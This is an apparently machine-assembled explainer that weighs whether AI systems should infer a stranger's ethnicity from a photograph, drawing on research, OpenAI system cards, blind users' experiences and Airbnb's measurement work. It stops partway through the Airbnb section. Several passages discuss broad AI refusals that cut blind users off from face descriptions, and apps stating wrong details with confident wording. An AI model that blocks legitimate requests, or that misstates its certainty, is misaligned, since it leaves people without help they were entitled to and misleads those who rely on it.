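# Should AI systems infer ethnicity from images, and by whose classification rules?

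## What it means to infer ethnicity from an image

Inferring ethnicity from an image means assigning a person to an ethnic or racial group based on a photograph. People often do this to strangers, and computer programs can do it too. In the simplest case, a user uploads a photograph of a stranger to an AI chatbot and asks what ethnicity the person is.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot the ethnicity of a woman in a photograph. She is about thirty, with dark wavy hair and olive skin, and is at a bus stop. The chatbot could refuse, saying that nobody can tell a person's ethnicity from a picture, and offer to describe the scene instead. It could say that many people would probably take her for Middle Eastern or southern European, but that looks are a poor guide and the guess may be wrong. Or it could answer only "Middle Eastern".

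When OpenAI first opened its GPT-4 model to images, it had the model refuse a wider class of questions about people. The *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023), the safety report for that release, describes these as requests for ungrounded inferences, meaning claims that the user's image or text does not justify. OpenAI called refusing them "a conservative approach" and hoped to relax it later in low-risk contexts. Whether a guess at the woman's ethnicity is ungrounded depends on what the guess claims about her, and the word "ethnicity" leaves that open.

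### Race, ethnicity and what a camera records

Race and ethnicity are both ways of sorting people by presumed descent. The US National Academies, in *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), define race as a system for classifying and ranking people according to beliefs about shared ancestry and innate biological similarity. They define ethnicity as a system for classifying people according to claims of shared heritage, often based on perceived cultural similarities such as language, religion and beliefs. Ethnicity, the newer idea, became popular in the United States in the early 1900s as a way to describe differences among Americans of European origin, and its users meant it as something distinct from race.

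Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, found no consensus definition of race or ethnicity, and noted that researchers often treat the terms as synonyms or write "race/ethnicity" to avoid choosing between them. A chatbot user who asks about a stranger's ethnicity has probably not decided which of the two they mean either.

Neither race nor ethnicity is a biological type. The *AABA Statement on Race & Racism* (Ackermann, Athreya et al., 2019), written for the American Association of Biological Anthropologists, explains that facial features, skin colour and hair type vary gradually from place to place, with no breaks at the boundaries between racial categories. Similar looks have also arisen in distantly related populations that adapted to similar environments. The statement stresses that race is real as a social fact, because societies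 have long organised themselves around it and treated people accordingly.

Anyone who wants to count people by race or ethnicity needs a classification scheme, which is a fixed list of categories with rules for assigning people to them. The US Office of Management and Budget sets one for all federal data. Its *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) describes the categories as "socio-political constructs" and does not attempt to define them biologically or genetically. Other countries use different lists.

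Ethnic classifications draw on ancestry, culture and appearance, but a photograph records only appearance, and does so imperfectly. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), the paper behind a large public collection of labelled face photographs, points out that lighting heavily affects measured skin colour and that one person's skin colour can change over time. It also notes that Asian immigrants in Latin America can be of Latino ethnicity. A portrait could not show this, because the language people speak at home and the country they grew up in leave no reliable trace on the face. Religion is often just as invisible, and for some people it can matter more to identity than country of origin or skin colour, as Lu and colleagues observe using Jewish populations as an example.

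### Three questions inside one request

The user's question about the woman at the bus stop could be about how she identifies, how other people see her, or where her ancestors lived. Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, argued that the word "race" covers several such variables, which are correlated but distinct. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, brought Roth's distinctions to computer scientists, many of whom had been treating race as one fixed attribute of a person.

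A woman's self-identification is the ethnicity or race she gives when someone asks. Roth lists two forms of it. She answers an open question ("how would you describe yourself?") in her own words, while on a form with boxes she picks the closest option. She might call herself Assyrian in conversation and tick "White" or "Other" on a form, and be sincere both times.

Observer ascription is the ethnicity or race that someone else assigns to the woman from her appearance or other cues. The result is her perceived ethnicity, which may not match her own identity at all. Hanna and colleagues separate ascription at first sight from ascription after some interaction, since an accent or a surname can change an observer's mind. They also list reflected race, the race a person believes others take her to be. Perceived ethnicity depends on who is looking, so the same woman could seem local to viewers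 in Beirut and "Middle Eastern" to viewers in Oslo.

The ancestry question has no answer until someone chooses a date and a set of place names, although it looks like the most factual of the three. The National Academies give the example of people in Palermo, who could be labelled Sicilian, Italian, Mediterranean or European. Researchers often go back only as far as the birthplaces of parents or grandparents. Family trees overlap more the further back they go, and people alive today probably all have the same genealogical ancestors from several thousand years ago. Someone who asks where the woman's ancestors lived usually means a few recent generations but hasn't decided how many.

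A photograph gives direct evidence on only one of these questions, how others would see her. On the other two, it gives only correlated evidence. Hanna and colleagues note in a footnote that a computer vision system can "see" only the objective and phenotypical, that is, visible physical traits. *Capturing Complexity in the United States* (2012), a study of how race relates to inequality, distinguishes self-identification, which reflects personal history, ancestry and socialization, from ascription, which draws largely on appearance. A person's self-identification sometimes differs from the race others ascribe to them.

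The wording of an answer therefore matters. "Many people would take her for Middle Eastern" is a claim about observers, and the photograph is reasonable evidence for it. "She is Middle Eastern" could be a claim about observers, her identity or her family, but a reader will most naturally take it as a claim about her identity or family, for which the photograph is weaker evidence.

### How a program produces a label

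Two kinds of program can infer ethnicity from an image. The older is the face-attribute classifier, which sorts face images into fixed categories for attributes such as age, gender or race. FairFace shows how developers build one.

Inferring ethnicity from an image starts with choosing a list of categories. Kärkkäinen and Joo began with categories from the US Census Bureau. They counted Latino as a race that viewers can judge from the face, although they had just given the example of an Asian immigrant with a Latino ethnicity. They added Middle Eastern and divided Asian into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian. Then they dropped Hawaiian and Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very few photographs of them. Seven categories remained: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

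Kärkkäinen and Joo's collection contains 108,501 face images, most of them from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each face to three of them. If at least two agreed, their choice became the label.

During training, a neural network takes in the pixels of a photograph and computes one raw score per category. The usual design converts these scores into shares that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The training procedure compares the shares with the annotators' label and adjusts the network's internal settings so that the labelled category's share would be slightly higher next time. After many thousands of photographs, the network has learned whatever visual patterns go with each label.

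The program labels a new photograph with the category that has the highest share. For the woman at the bus stop, the shares might be 0.41 for Middle Eastern, 0.33 for White, 0.19 for Latino and 0.07 for the other four categories together. The program would print "Middle Eastern", and users would not see that White was a close second unless the developers chose to display the shares. A share of 0.41 also doesn't guarantee that such answers are right 41% of the time.

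The scores for the seven categories must add up to one, so the program also can't output "none of these". A classifier with FairFace's list will label a photograph of a Native Hawaiian man as something else, possibly with a high score.

A vision-language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, converts an image into numbers that a language model processes alongside the user's words to write a reply. Its developers do not have to give it a list of ethnicities. It learns from a very large body of images and text, in which the words accompanying a face may have come from the person pictured, a photographer or a newspaper. Its reply can therefore be "Persian", "maybe Filipino or Indonesian", "Mediterranean-looking" or a long explanation of why the question is hard. These replies mix nationality, region, ancestry and appearance, much as ordinary speech does. The model can also use the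 rest of the picture, such as a headscarf or a shop sign in Arabic, which a classifier given only a cropped face does not receive.

A user can limit a vision-language model's answers through the prompt. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked two such models, PaliGemma and LLaVA-NeXT, to identify the race of the main person in each image as Black, Asian, Indian, Latino or Hispanic, Middle Eastern or White. They also told LLaVA-NeXT to reply with a single word or phrase. Under those instructions, a vision-language model behaves much like a classifier, and whoever writes the prompt supplies the classification scheme.

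### What "accuracy" measures

Developers usually summarise performance as accuracy, the share of test photographs on which the program's output matches the reference label, which is the answer the testers treat as correct. For ethnicity, that label can come from the person in the picture or from people who looked at the picture, and accuracy measures something different in each case.

FairFace took the second route. Kärkkäinen and Joo call the workers' majority choice "ground-truth". *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) uses the same labels but renames them "observed race", because they record how annotators saw the people pictured, not how those people identify. The new name is better. Suppose the woman at the bus stop comes from a Greek family and would tick "White", but two of three workers chose "Middle Eastern". A program that outputs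 "Middle Eastern" would match the workers' label but not her own.

A program that perfectly matched annotators' labels would reproduce those annotators' judgments. That would be useful if the aim is to know how such people see a face, although different annotators might have produced different labels. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), which compares racial categories across face datasets, cites evidence that people's own racial identity affects how they classify others.

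The way testers assemble the labels also affects which faces are included in the test. When three FairFace workers gave three different answers, Kärkkäinen and Joo sent the photograph to three more, and discarded it if those could not agree either. A test on the remaining images therefore omits some of the faces that people found hardest to classify. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on the first round of labels and re-checked by hand the photographs on which the model and the workers disagreed. That would catch many mistakes, but not those that the model and the workers both made.

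Measured accuracy also depends on the list of categories. AlDahoul and colleagues scored some of their outputs after merging FairFace's two East and Southeast Asian groups into a single "Asian" category. A program that confuses Vietnamese with Korean faces makes an error under the seven-category list but not under the six-category one. UTKFace, another collection they used, has only five classes, so if annotators took the woman at the bus stop for Middle Eastern, her label would be "Others". An accuracy figure for ethnicity means little unless the reader knows whose labels it uses and which list they came from.

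There are three main positions on what a system should do when a user asks it to infer someone's ethnicity from an image. One is that it should refuse. Another is that it should answer, but say that the answer is a guess and how confident it is. The third is that it should not guess about individuals, and that guesses are acceptable only when they are combined to measure groups. The three positions disagree about how often observers' judgments differ from people's self-identification, whose categories the system would use, how accurate the systems are and for whom, what effects refusals and hedged answers have in practice, and how much the purpose of the request and the law should change the answer.

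## The case for refusing

There are four separate arguments that a system should decline to name a stranger's ethnicity, and a reader can accept one and reject the others. Most of the scholars who made them were writing about face-attribute classifiers and the photographs used to train them. Applying their reasoning to a chatbot asked about a single photograph is a further step, which some of them never took.

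### Identity is not visible

If ethnicity depends largely on things that a photograph does not record, a photograph is not enough evidence to infer it. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, divide identity into a visible part, which includes skin colour, face shape, clothing and mannerisms, and an invisible part, which includes a person's own sense of who they are and much of the history that formed it. They examined 92 image databases used in facial analysis research and concluded that the people who built them had reduced identity to its visible part.

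The builders labelled individual images by race in 15 of the databases but described how they did so for only six of them. Yet they wrote at length about lighting, image quality and camera angles. As Scheuerman and colleagues point out, there is an agreed way to measure an angle, but there is no agreed way to measure race from a picture.

Greater accuracy would not solve this problem. Suppose a program's answers matched what people say about themselves nine times out of ten. That would be good evidence about the woman at the bus stop if ethnicity were like blood type. But if her ethnicity depends partly on how she understands herself, she is the authority on it, and the program has only found that she resembles other people who gave a certain answer. If she is the one in ten for whom the program's answer conflicts with her own, the user has no way of knowing.

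US census interviewers used to record a person's race by looking at them, but the 1960 census began asking people to identify themselves. Hanna and colleagues, who recount this change, quote a sociologist who called it a "fundamental redefinition of race". A program that assigns race from a face uses the method the census gave up.

Hanna and colleagues also give the best reply to this objection. They recommend that studies of racial profiling measure observed race, because police officers act on what they see. The objection therefore does not apply to an answer worded as a claim about how observers would classify a person.

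### Physiognomy by machine

Physiognomy is the practice of judging a person's character from outward features, especially the face. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, trace it back to ancient Mesopotamia and describe how later versions helped people justify slavery, forced sterilisation and genocide. They see a revival in recent studies that use neural networks to predict criminality or sexual orientation from photographs, and they list race among the labels such studies infer.

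*Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (Stark and Hutson, 2022), a law review article, takes the charge furthest. It defines physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer or rank people's character, capabilities, future prospects or "protected class status" from their bodies or behaviour. Protected class status includes race, so a program that labels a face "Latino" qualifies even if it infers nothing about character.

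Stark and Hutson argue that developers treat the labels somebody attached to the photographs as facts about the people pictured, and then read the trained program's output as a finding about faces. They call this reification, which means treating a classification that people invented as if it existed in nature. They compare it with phrenology, in which people built an elaborate science around reading mental faculties from the shape of the skull, though those faculties did not exist.

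Racial categories have a legal and political history that the labels don't show. According to Hanna and colleagues, before 1952, when US law still restricted naturalisation by race, people could cite Iranians as evidence both for and against a claim to be white, even though Iranian faces were the same in both arguments.

Some engineers still write in the way these critics object to. *Transfer Learning-Based Ethnicity Recognition Using Arbitrary Images Captured Through Diverse Imaging Sensors*, a 2026 paper, describes ethnic classification as sorting people by shared traits such as cultural identification, nationality, language or customs, but also states that a person's face conveys their ethnicity. A face does not convey a language or a custom, so the two statements rely on different meanings of "ethnicity".

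A machine can also make a guess seem more authoritative than it is. *Facing Identity* (2024), a study of face-based AI, says this gives "faux legitimacy" to one particular view of the face, which people then take to be objective. It describes an app called Giggle, which used facial recognition to check whether a new user was a woman before letting her in. A wrong guess from the app looks like a test result, when the same guess from a doorman would be treated as an opinion.

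On this view, high accuracy makes the problem worse, because people can mistake a race classifier's success for proof that race is a biological fact. Andrews and colleagues discuss a similar case, a study by Wang and Kosinski in which a program classified sexual orientation from face photographs with 81% accuracy for men and 71% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape sexual orientation, but a program can predict a label well without showing anything about its cause.

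Stark and Hutson reject the idea that developers could fix physiognomic AI with better data: "All the data in the world cannot salvage conceptual and moral bankruptcy." They call for its abolition. They want lawmakers to declare it unfair and deceptive in itself, because regulators would otherwise have to argue over whether each product works, on terms that favour its developer.

The charge of physiognomy is much stronger against a criminality detector than against a cautious answer about ethnicity. "Many people would take her for Middle Eastern" does not describe her character. Stark and Hutson can include such answers only by using a definition so broad that it also covers software that merely detects whether a picture contains a face. They accept that this groups seemingly harmless technologies with harmful ones, and answer that many common technologies do rest on physiognomic ideas.

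Refusal may also leave in place the assumption that these categories are natural. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, tested image models from Google and OpenAI that would not say from a photograph whether a person was gay. The same models often complied when asked to make a face look gay or straight as well as Hispanic, Black, White or Asian. A separate classifier could tell the "Hispanic" pictures from the "White" ones with up to 99.8% accuracy. So a model can refuse to state a sensitive trait and still produce a stereotyped image of it on request.

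### The person pictured has no say

The woman at the bus stop did not ask for a label, will probably never see it and cannot correct it. Scheuerman and colleagues contrast one-sided systems, which classify people without their consent, with interactive ones, which would give people some control over how the system identifies them. A chatbot that answers a stranger's question about her ethnicity is one-sided, unlike a form that asks her to state it.

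Agreeing to be photographed is different from agreeing to have one's ethnicity inferred from the photograph. *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions*, a 2026 review, makes the same distinction for software that looks for signs of mental illness in faces. It recommends that researchers ask separately for consent to record someone and consent to infer their mental health, and it warns that a video's being public does not establish consent to the inference.

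People also can't easily tell what their pictures reveal about them. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) summarises research in which vision-language models inferred people's demographics, location, economic status and lifestyle from seemingly innocuous pictures. Several pictures of the same person allow a more detailed profile than one. Someone who posts holiday photographs has not knowingly published this information.

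People can have little say in the race a dataset assigns them. Scheuerman and colleagues describe how the creators of MORPH, a face database drawn from public records, found 33 people whose records gave inconsistent races and chose labels for them without asking them. For some, the creators used the label that appeared on at least half of the images. For others, they looked at the photographs and chose a race if the team broadly agreed, or entered "Other" if guessing was too hard.

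A label can also stay in use when the people using it don't know how it was assigned. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, gave high scores to Black and white defendants at different rates. The race data came from a county sheriff's office in Florida. One of the journalists later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. It might have asked them, copied other records or relied on an officer's impression. A defendant whose label was wrong would not have known whom to ask about it.

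Some researchers who infer ethnicity have broken consent rules. IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards* reports that Curtin University in Australia found one of its professors had not obtained informed consent for a study that used facial features to predict whether a person was Uyghur, Tibetan or Korean. Stark and Hutson doubt that following consent procedures would be enough, and think that notice and consent mostly serve to make such systems look legitimate.

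One reply to the argument from consent is that people guess at strangers' ethnicity every day, and nobody needs a bystander's permission to describe her to a friend. If a chatbot gives its answer to one user and nobody stores it, there is no lasting label to correct, so the argument applies mainly to databases and the decisions people base on them.

### Persecutors can ask too

Hanna and colleagues argue that anyone who uses racial classifications should ask who is doing the classifying and for what purpose. The developer of a public chatbot cannot know the purpose, because a user who asks for the ethnicity of a woman photographed at a bus stop may be writing a novel or looking for an immigrant to attack.

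States have used racial classification to persecute people. Scheuerman and colleagues cite apartheid South Africa and the Rwandan genocide, where people defined racial difference partly by features of the skull. Software can now do the sorting, and Coda Story has reported that most of China's billion-dollar facial recognition start-ups sold police a tool for telling Uyghurs from other people. Chelsea Barabas, a researcher at MIT, believes that researchers with harmless aims contribute to this. Weiss (2020) quotes her as calling it negligent to design a facial recognition algorithm for medical research without thinking about how police could use it.

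If a system refuses everyone, its developer does not have to guess at anyone's motives. On this view, an honest user loses little by being refused, while an answer given to a malicious user could seriously harm the person pictured. Poor accuracy would not protect people, because an attacker who gets the wrong label will still attack somebody.

But a police force that wants to sort faces by ethnicity can train its own classifier on public data such as the FairFace photographs, so a chatbot's refusals would mostly hinder individuals who lack the skill or money to do the same.

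### OpenAI's refusals in 2023

The GPT-4V system card, from September 2023, describes the fullest early example of refusal as a policy in a widely used product. That policy is now in the past, and the card does not show how current models behave.

OpenAI first tested how well the model recognised race, gender and age. It showed the model photographs from public face collections, including FairFace, and had it choose from five answers. OpenAI reported that the model did about equally well on all three traits, and gave the gap between the groups with the best and worst results.

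Despite these results, OpenAI added refusals for most requests about sensitive traits. It explained that the way people used a model could still cause harm even if the model performed equally well for every group. It cited Simone Browne's *Dark Matters* and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, two books on race and technology that Stark and Hutson also draw on.

OpenAI's system card lists race and age as sensitive traits and treats ungrounded inferences as a separate class, such as guessing what job a woman in a picture has or which of several people is more dangerous. So its stated reason for refusing to name a person's race was the harm that might result. This reason is closer to the argument from misuse than to the argument that identity can't be seen in an image, and it would apply even if the model were always right.

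The worry about ungrounded inferences came from tests of early versions of the model. When testers made it choose between options and explain its choice, it often produced stereotypes. When one tester asked it to advise a woman in a picture, its answer focused on her body weight and body positivity.

OpenAI then trained the model to refuse, using requests that its testers had collected. If a user sent a photograph and asked about the person's personality type, OpenAI wanted the model to reply, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." It counted a refusal as correct in style only if it was concise. Users don't learn from such a reply why a face is poor evidence, which is the point that someone persuaded by the invisibility argument would most want to get across.

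OpenAI did not treat this conservative approach as final, and it described its refusals about people in general as "fairly broad but imperfect". It left open whether models should infer race, gender or emotions from images at all, and whether blind users, many of whom had asked during testing for descriptions of faces, should get special consideration.

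## The case for answering with stated uncertainty

An AI system could answer by predicting how observers would classify the person's ethnicity, saying which observers it means and how uncertain the prediction is, and listing the categories it chose from. The two main arguments for answering this way are that blind people should be able to learn what sighted people see at a glance, and that any user learns more from an honest guess than from a refusal.

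### Equal access

Blind people were among the first to lose access to information when OpenAI restricted what GPT-4V would say about faces. In March 2023 Be My Eyes, a company that connects blind people with sighted volunteers through a phone app, began piloting Be My AI, a tool that used GPT-4V to describe users' photographs. The pilot ran until early August with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers, according to OpenAI, and by September 16,000 people were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly asked for the visible characteristics of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that a sighted person gets this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror.

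During the test, the descriptions of faces stopped. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* describes the case of Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster in New Zealand who lost them. David Redmond described the arguments in Facebook groups as "at boiling point". In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes accepted that OpenAI had legitimate privacy reasons for blurring or omitting faces, but said it shared its users' frustration. It wanted the app to describe strangers, not name them. Without descriptions, it said, blind people found it hard to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs.

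Checking one's own appearance is the easiest case, because the person pictured is also the person asking. Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, uses the app as a mirror. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* quotes her as saying that many blind people find this "both empowering and disorienting at once".

All these complaints were about faces in general, and the best evidence on race in particular is older. For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 people who use screen readers, programs that read a screen's text aloud. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, and the other eight were transgender or non-binary, so they had reason to care about how software would describe them as well as what it would tell them.

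Nineteen of the 25 participants said it was extremely important to know what people looked like when a conversation was about identity. About half wanted to know who appears in films and advertisements, and about half whom they were talking to. Sophie, an Indian participant, learned that a colleague was Black only when the colleague mentioned it while complaining about unequal pay. Sophie would have talked to her about such things earlier if she had known. Another participant, Kai, posted a photograph to introduce herself to a large training group, and someone who saw it invited her to a subgroup for people of colour, whom she could not have found by looking at their photographs.

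Other blind people often assume that Sophie is white because of how she talks. Several participants admitted that they too guessed at race from voices and turns of phrase, and were uncomfortable about relying on stereotypes. So a refusal leaves blind people to guess at ethnicity from voices, which may well be worse evidence than faces.

Be My AI later named ethnicities, at least sometimes. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 visually impaired users of the app and studied 50 of its descriptions. One woman was pleased when the app told her that a friend was East Asian, and said that a blind person doesn't always know this. Eight of the 14 had run into inaccurate or insensitive descriptions of people, mostly of their gender or age. One objected that the app called a woman old because her hair was grey. The study is good evidence that some blind people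 welcome being told someone's ethnicity, but one correct description doesn't show how often the app gets ethnicity right.

Blind people also disagree about whether software should do this. When Bennett and colleagues asked participants to weigh better access against the risk of misrepresentation, six wanted companies to release AI descriptions of appearance and improve them later. Nine wanted companies to deal with bias first, and ten doubted that such descriptions were appropriate at all. One participant, Parker, favoured "something rather than nothing", even if the app got some people's identities wrong. Another, Yvonne, thought biased descriptions were especially dangerous for blind people, who would rely on them in place of sight. Bennett and colleagues sided with the cautious participants and proposed that software help human writers compose descriptions instead. They recruited mainly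 through activist groups, so the split may not match opinion among blind people generally. They also did the interviews before chatbots could describe images in detail.

The equal-access argument also doesn't support answering sighted users, since a sighted user who uploads a photograph of the woman at the bus stop has already seen her. On this argument alone, a company could answer blind users and refuse everyone else. Microsoft made a similar distinction in 2022, though not for race. *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that Microsoft's general face-analysis service would stop inferring emotion, gender and age, among other attributes, but that the company would keep using these functions in Seeing AI, its app for blind people. A general chatbot usually doesn't know whether its user is blind, and asking for proof would put a new burden on the people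 the exception is meant to help.

### What a user learns from a hedged answer

The argument from honesty applies to sighted users too. If a chatbot replies only that it can't help, the user cannot tell whether the question has no answer, the system lacks the ability, or the developer has forbidden it. A refusal that says nobody can tell ethnicity from a photograph is only partly true, because a model may predict fairly well what ethnicity observers would assign.

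Leaving a trait out silently is no better. One user whom Xie and colleagues interviewed sent the app a picture of a woman with short hair, and the app described her only as a person. The user could not tell whether it was unsure or following a rule against naming gender. If the app had said it was unsure, the user could have asked someone else.

People also learn how far to trust a tool by trying it on things they already know. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study with blind and low-vision people, lists testing an app's accuracy among participants' reasons for using it. A user could test an app's guesses about ethnicity on photographs of friends and discover that it is bad at telling Koreans from Vietnamese, or that it calls every Brazilian Latino, but only if the app answers.

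Users need to be told how uncertain an answer is. Be My AI's testers complained to OpenAI about errors that the app delivered with "misleading matter-of-fact confidence", such as a menu item that was not on the menu. Describing someone as "Middle Eastern" without stating the uncertainty could mislead in the same way, and a blind user can't look at the image to check.

### OpenAI's rule for voices

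In 2024 OpenAI adopted a policy of hedged answers to some questions about people's voices for GPT-4o, a model that could take speech as input. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) sorts inferences about a speaker into two classes. OpenAI trained the model to refuse ungrounded inferences, which "could not be determined solely from audio content", such as the speaker's race, occupation, religious beliefs or intelligence. It trained the model to hedge on sensitive trait attributions, which someone could plausibly make from the audio alone, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI's example of a hedged answer about accent was, "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

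In OpenAI's tests, the share of questions the model handled correctly rose from 0.60 in an early version to 0.84 in the released one. OpenAI counted both refusals to guess race and hedged replies about accent as correct and reported them together, so the improvement could have come mostly from better refusals or mostly from better hedging.

OpenAI separated the two classes on the grounds that audio can plausibly settle nationality and can't settle race, which is hard to defend. Nationality is a legal status, not a property of the sound like an accent, so a recording supports a claim about it only through a correlation, as it would a claim about race. A man who grew up in Leeds and holds an Indian passport, for example, will sound British. The correlation may be stronger for nationality, or a wrong guess about race may do more harm. Either would be a respectable reason for treating the two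 differently, but neither is the reason OpenAI gave.

If one applies the rule's list of traits to photographs, the system would still refuse to infer race. If one instead applies its test, which is whether the evidence supplied could support the inference, a hedged claim about how the person looks to others would be allowed. Skin tone and hair are to a photograph roughly what accent is to a recording. OpenAI's 2023 rules for images also support allowing such claims, since they listed race as a sensitive trait, and OpenAI chose hedging for sensitive traits in 2024.

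OpenAI did not draw that conclusion. Its 2024 rule and its score cover speech, and for images it said only that it had found no risks beyond those in its earlier safety reports. It also warned that attributing sensitive traits could help surveillance. Hedging does very little to prevent this, because someone sorting photographs to find members of a minority can ignore every "probably". Stated uncertainty is therefore a poor reply to the objection from misuse, though it answers the objection that identity is invisible well.

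### Three answers about one photograph

An AI system can say more or less about the woman at the bus stop. The most cautious useful answer describes only her visible features: "A woman of about thirty with olive skin and dark, wavy hair is standing at a bus stop."

Of the 25 people Bennett and colleagues interviewed, 24 thought concrete visual details were more appropriate than identity labels when a describer can't confirm how someone identifies. They give the example of a photograph of someone walking down a street with a cane. If the describer knows how the person identifies, the description can begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person". If not, it can say "a person with darker skin". For readers who know the person well, the name "Leila" may be enough.

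Some museums have a similar rule. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares Facebook's policy on alt text, the written image descriptions that screen readers read aloud, with those of two museums. The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York tells its writers to describe skin tone when it is clearly visible and to name an ethnicity only when they know and have verified it. Sina Bahram, who advised both museums, explained that skin colour "can be seen" and ethnicity "is inferred". Hanley and colleagues see merit in this approach because the person pictured stays free to define herself, and a blind reader can draw conclusions privately, as a sighted one does.

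A short list of features conveys less than seeing the person. Sighted people use many subtle cues, some of which they could not name, while a short description gives two or three obvious ones that the reader may over-interpret. Hoang, one of the people Bennett and colleagues interviewed, asked what "medium skin tone" means to someone who has never perceived colour. The choice of features is not neutral either. Hanley and colleagues point out that a very homogeneous society might have no reason to mention skin tone or eye shape at all. "Olive" suggests an ethnicity without stating it, since English speakers mostly use it for the skin of people they think of as Mediterranean or Middle Eastern. Two of Bennett's participants thought that sighted describers who make such assumptions should say so.

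A bolder answer adds how others might perceive her: "Many people in western Europe would probably take her for Middle Eastern or southern European, but looks are a poor guide to how she describes herself." This gives the social information that Kai and Sophie were missing. It also states the guess openly, so the user can question it. Without the phrase "in western Europe", the answer would treat one region's way of classifying people as universal.

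The user may drop the hedge when repeating the answer and describe the woman simply as "Middle Eastern". A more serious problem is that the same wording would fit almost any claim. "Many people would take him for a criminal" could be an accurate report of prejudice, and a system that said it on request would be spreading that prejudice. So a claim isn't justified just because it concerns perception. The interviews give some further reason in the case of ethnicity. Participants wanted to know how people are seen so that they could find others like themselves and judge when to speak. It is hard to think of a comparable use for a stranger's perceived criminality.

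The most explicit answer names a category and gives a confidence: "Choosing among White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino, annotators would most likely pick Middle Eastern (about 40%), then White (about 33%)." The user can see that the top two labels are close and which others the system could have picked. If the percentages are reliable, the user can also judge how much to rely on the guess.

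Showing users numerical confidence levels may not help them. Hanley and colleagues recount that Facebook tried showing one beside each tag in its automatic alt text, but users found the figures "cumbersome and hard to interpret". The company dropped them and began every description with "Image may contain". It then withheld tags unless the software was about 80% confident, with a threshold of up to 98% for a few more sensitive concepts. A company representative said that race would need a much higher threshold than usual.

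Under a threshold like that, the woman at the bus stop gets no label. The system would name ethnicity only for faces it classifies with high confidence, so a blind user would hear "Black" or "East Asian" about some people and nothing about the rest. The user could easily conclude that ethnicity is obvious from a face. A high threshold also addresses only doubt about whether the software has classified an image correctly. Hanley and colleagues distinguish this from doubt about whether the category is well defined or visible in the first place, which no confidence score measures. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, a 2025 study, explores conveying doubt by telling users how several AI descriptions of an image differ. For the bus stop photograph, this might mean reporting that some descriptions called the woman Lebanese and others Greek.

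Instead of choosing one of these answers in advance, a chatbot could begin with visible features and describe perceived ethnicity only when the user asks. Cooper Hewitt similarly writes a short and a long description of the same image, and screen readers read out the short one unless the visitor asks for more. Eleven of the 14 Be My AI users in Xie and colleagues' study asked the app follow-up questions. This approach would address Sophie's worry that a written description can draw more attention to race than a glance at the picture would. But the woman at the bus stop would still have no say, and 24 of the 25 people Bennett and colleagues interviewed thought that AI descriptions could be ethical only if people control how software describes them and can opt out of the analysis.

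## The case for inferring only to measure groups

A third policy still refuses to infer an individual's ethnicity but allows inference for group statistics. A company or researcher may label many images by perceived ethnicity and use the totals to look for discrimination.

The argument for this policy starts from the premise that people who discriminate by sight act on their impression of someone, as when a host turns a traveller away after seeing her photograph, without asking how she identifies. Airbnb, the home-rental company, says it measures perceived race because discrimination rests on perception, "regardless of whether that perception is accurate". Hanna and colleagues made the same point about police profiling.

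Statistics based on self-identification would understate some discrimination. Suppose again that the woman at the bus stop is from a Greek family and ticks "White", and that a host who dislikes Arabs mistakes her for one and declines her booking. The statistics would count this as a refusal of a white guest. That would slightly raise the refusal rate for white guests but not for Middle Eastern guests, so the gap between them would look smaller than it should.

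The argument holds only where the person or program making the decision relies on appearance or similar cues, such as a name. A lender whose software marks down certain neighbourhoods may never see its applicants. Self-identification is probably the better measure there, because nobody's impression of the applicants affects the decision.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb started Project Lighthouse in 2020 to measure gaps by perceived race in the United States, after travellers had used the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack to describe hosts who turned them away. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method for measuring how much more often hosts accept requests from guests perceived as white than from guests perceived as Black. Airbnb needs to link each guest's booking history to their perceived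 race, but it does not need to know who the guest is.

The process starts with a table of how many of each guest's requests hosts accepted and rejected. Software drops guests with very unusual histories and adjusts the other figures until at least k guests share every combination, a property called k-anonymity. For example, if one guest had one rejection and another had two, both get 1.5. Basu and colleagues set k to five. K-anonymity stops someone who can see Airbnb's booking records from picking out one guest by her history. The software then gives each guest a random number and discards the link between that number and the account.

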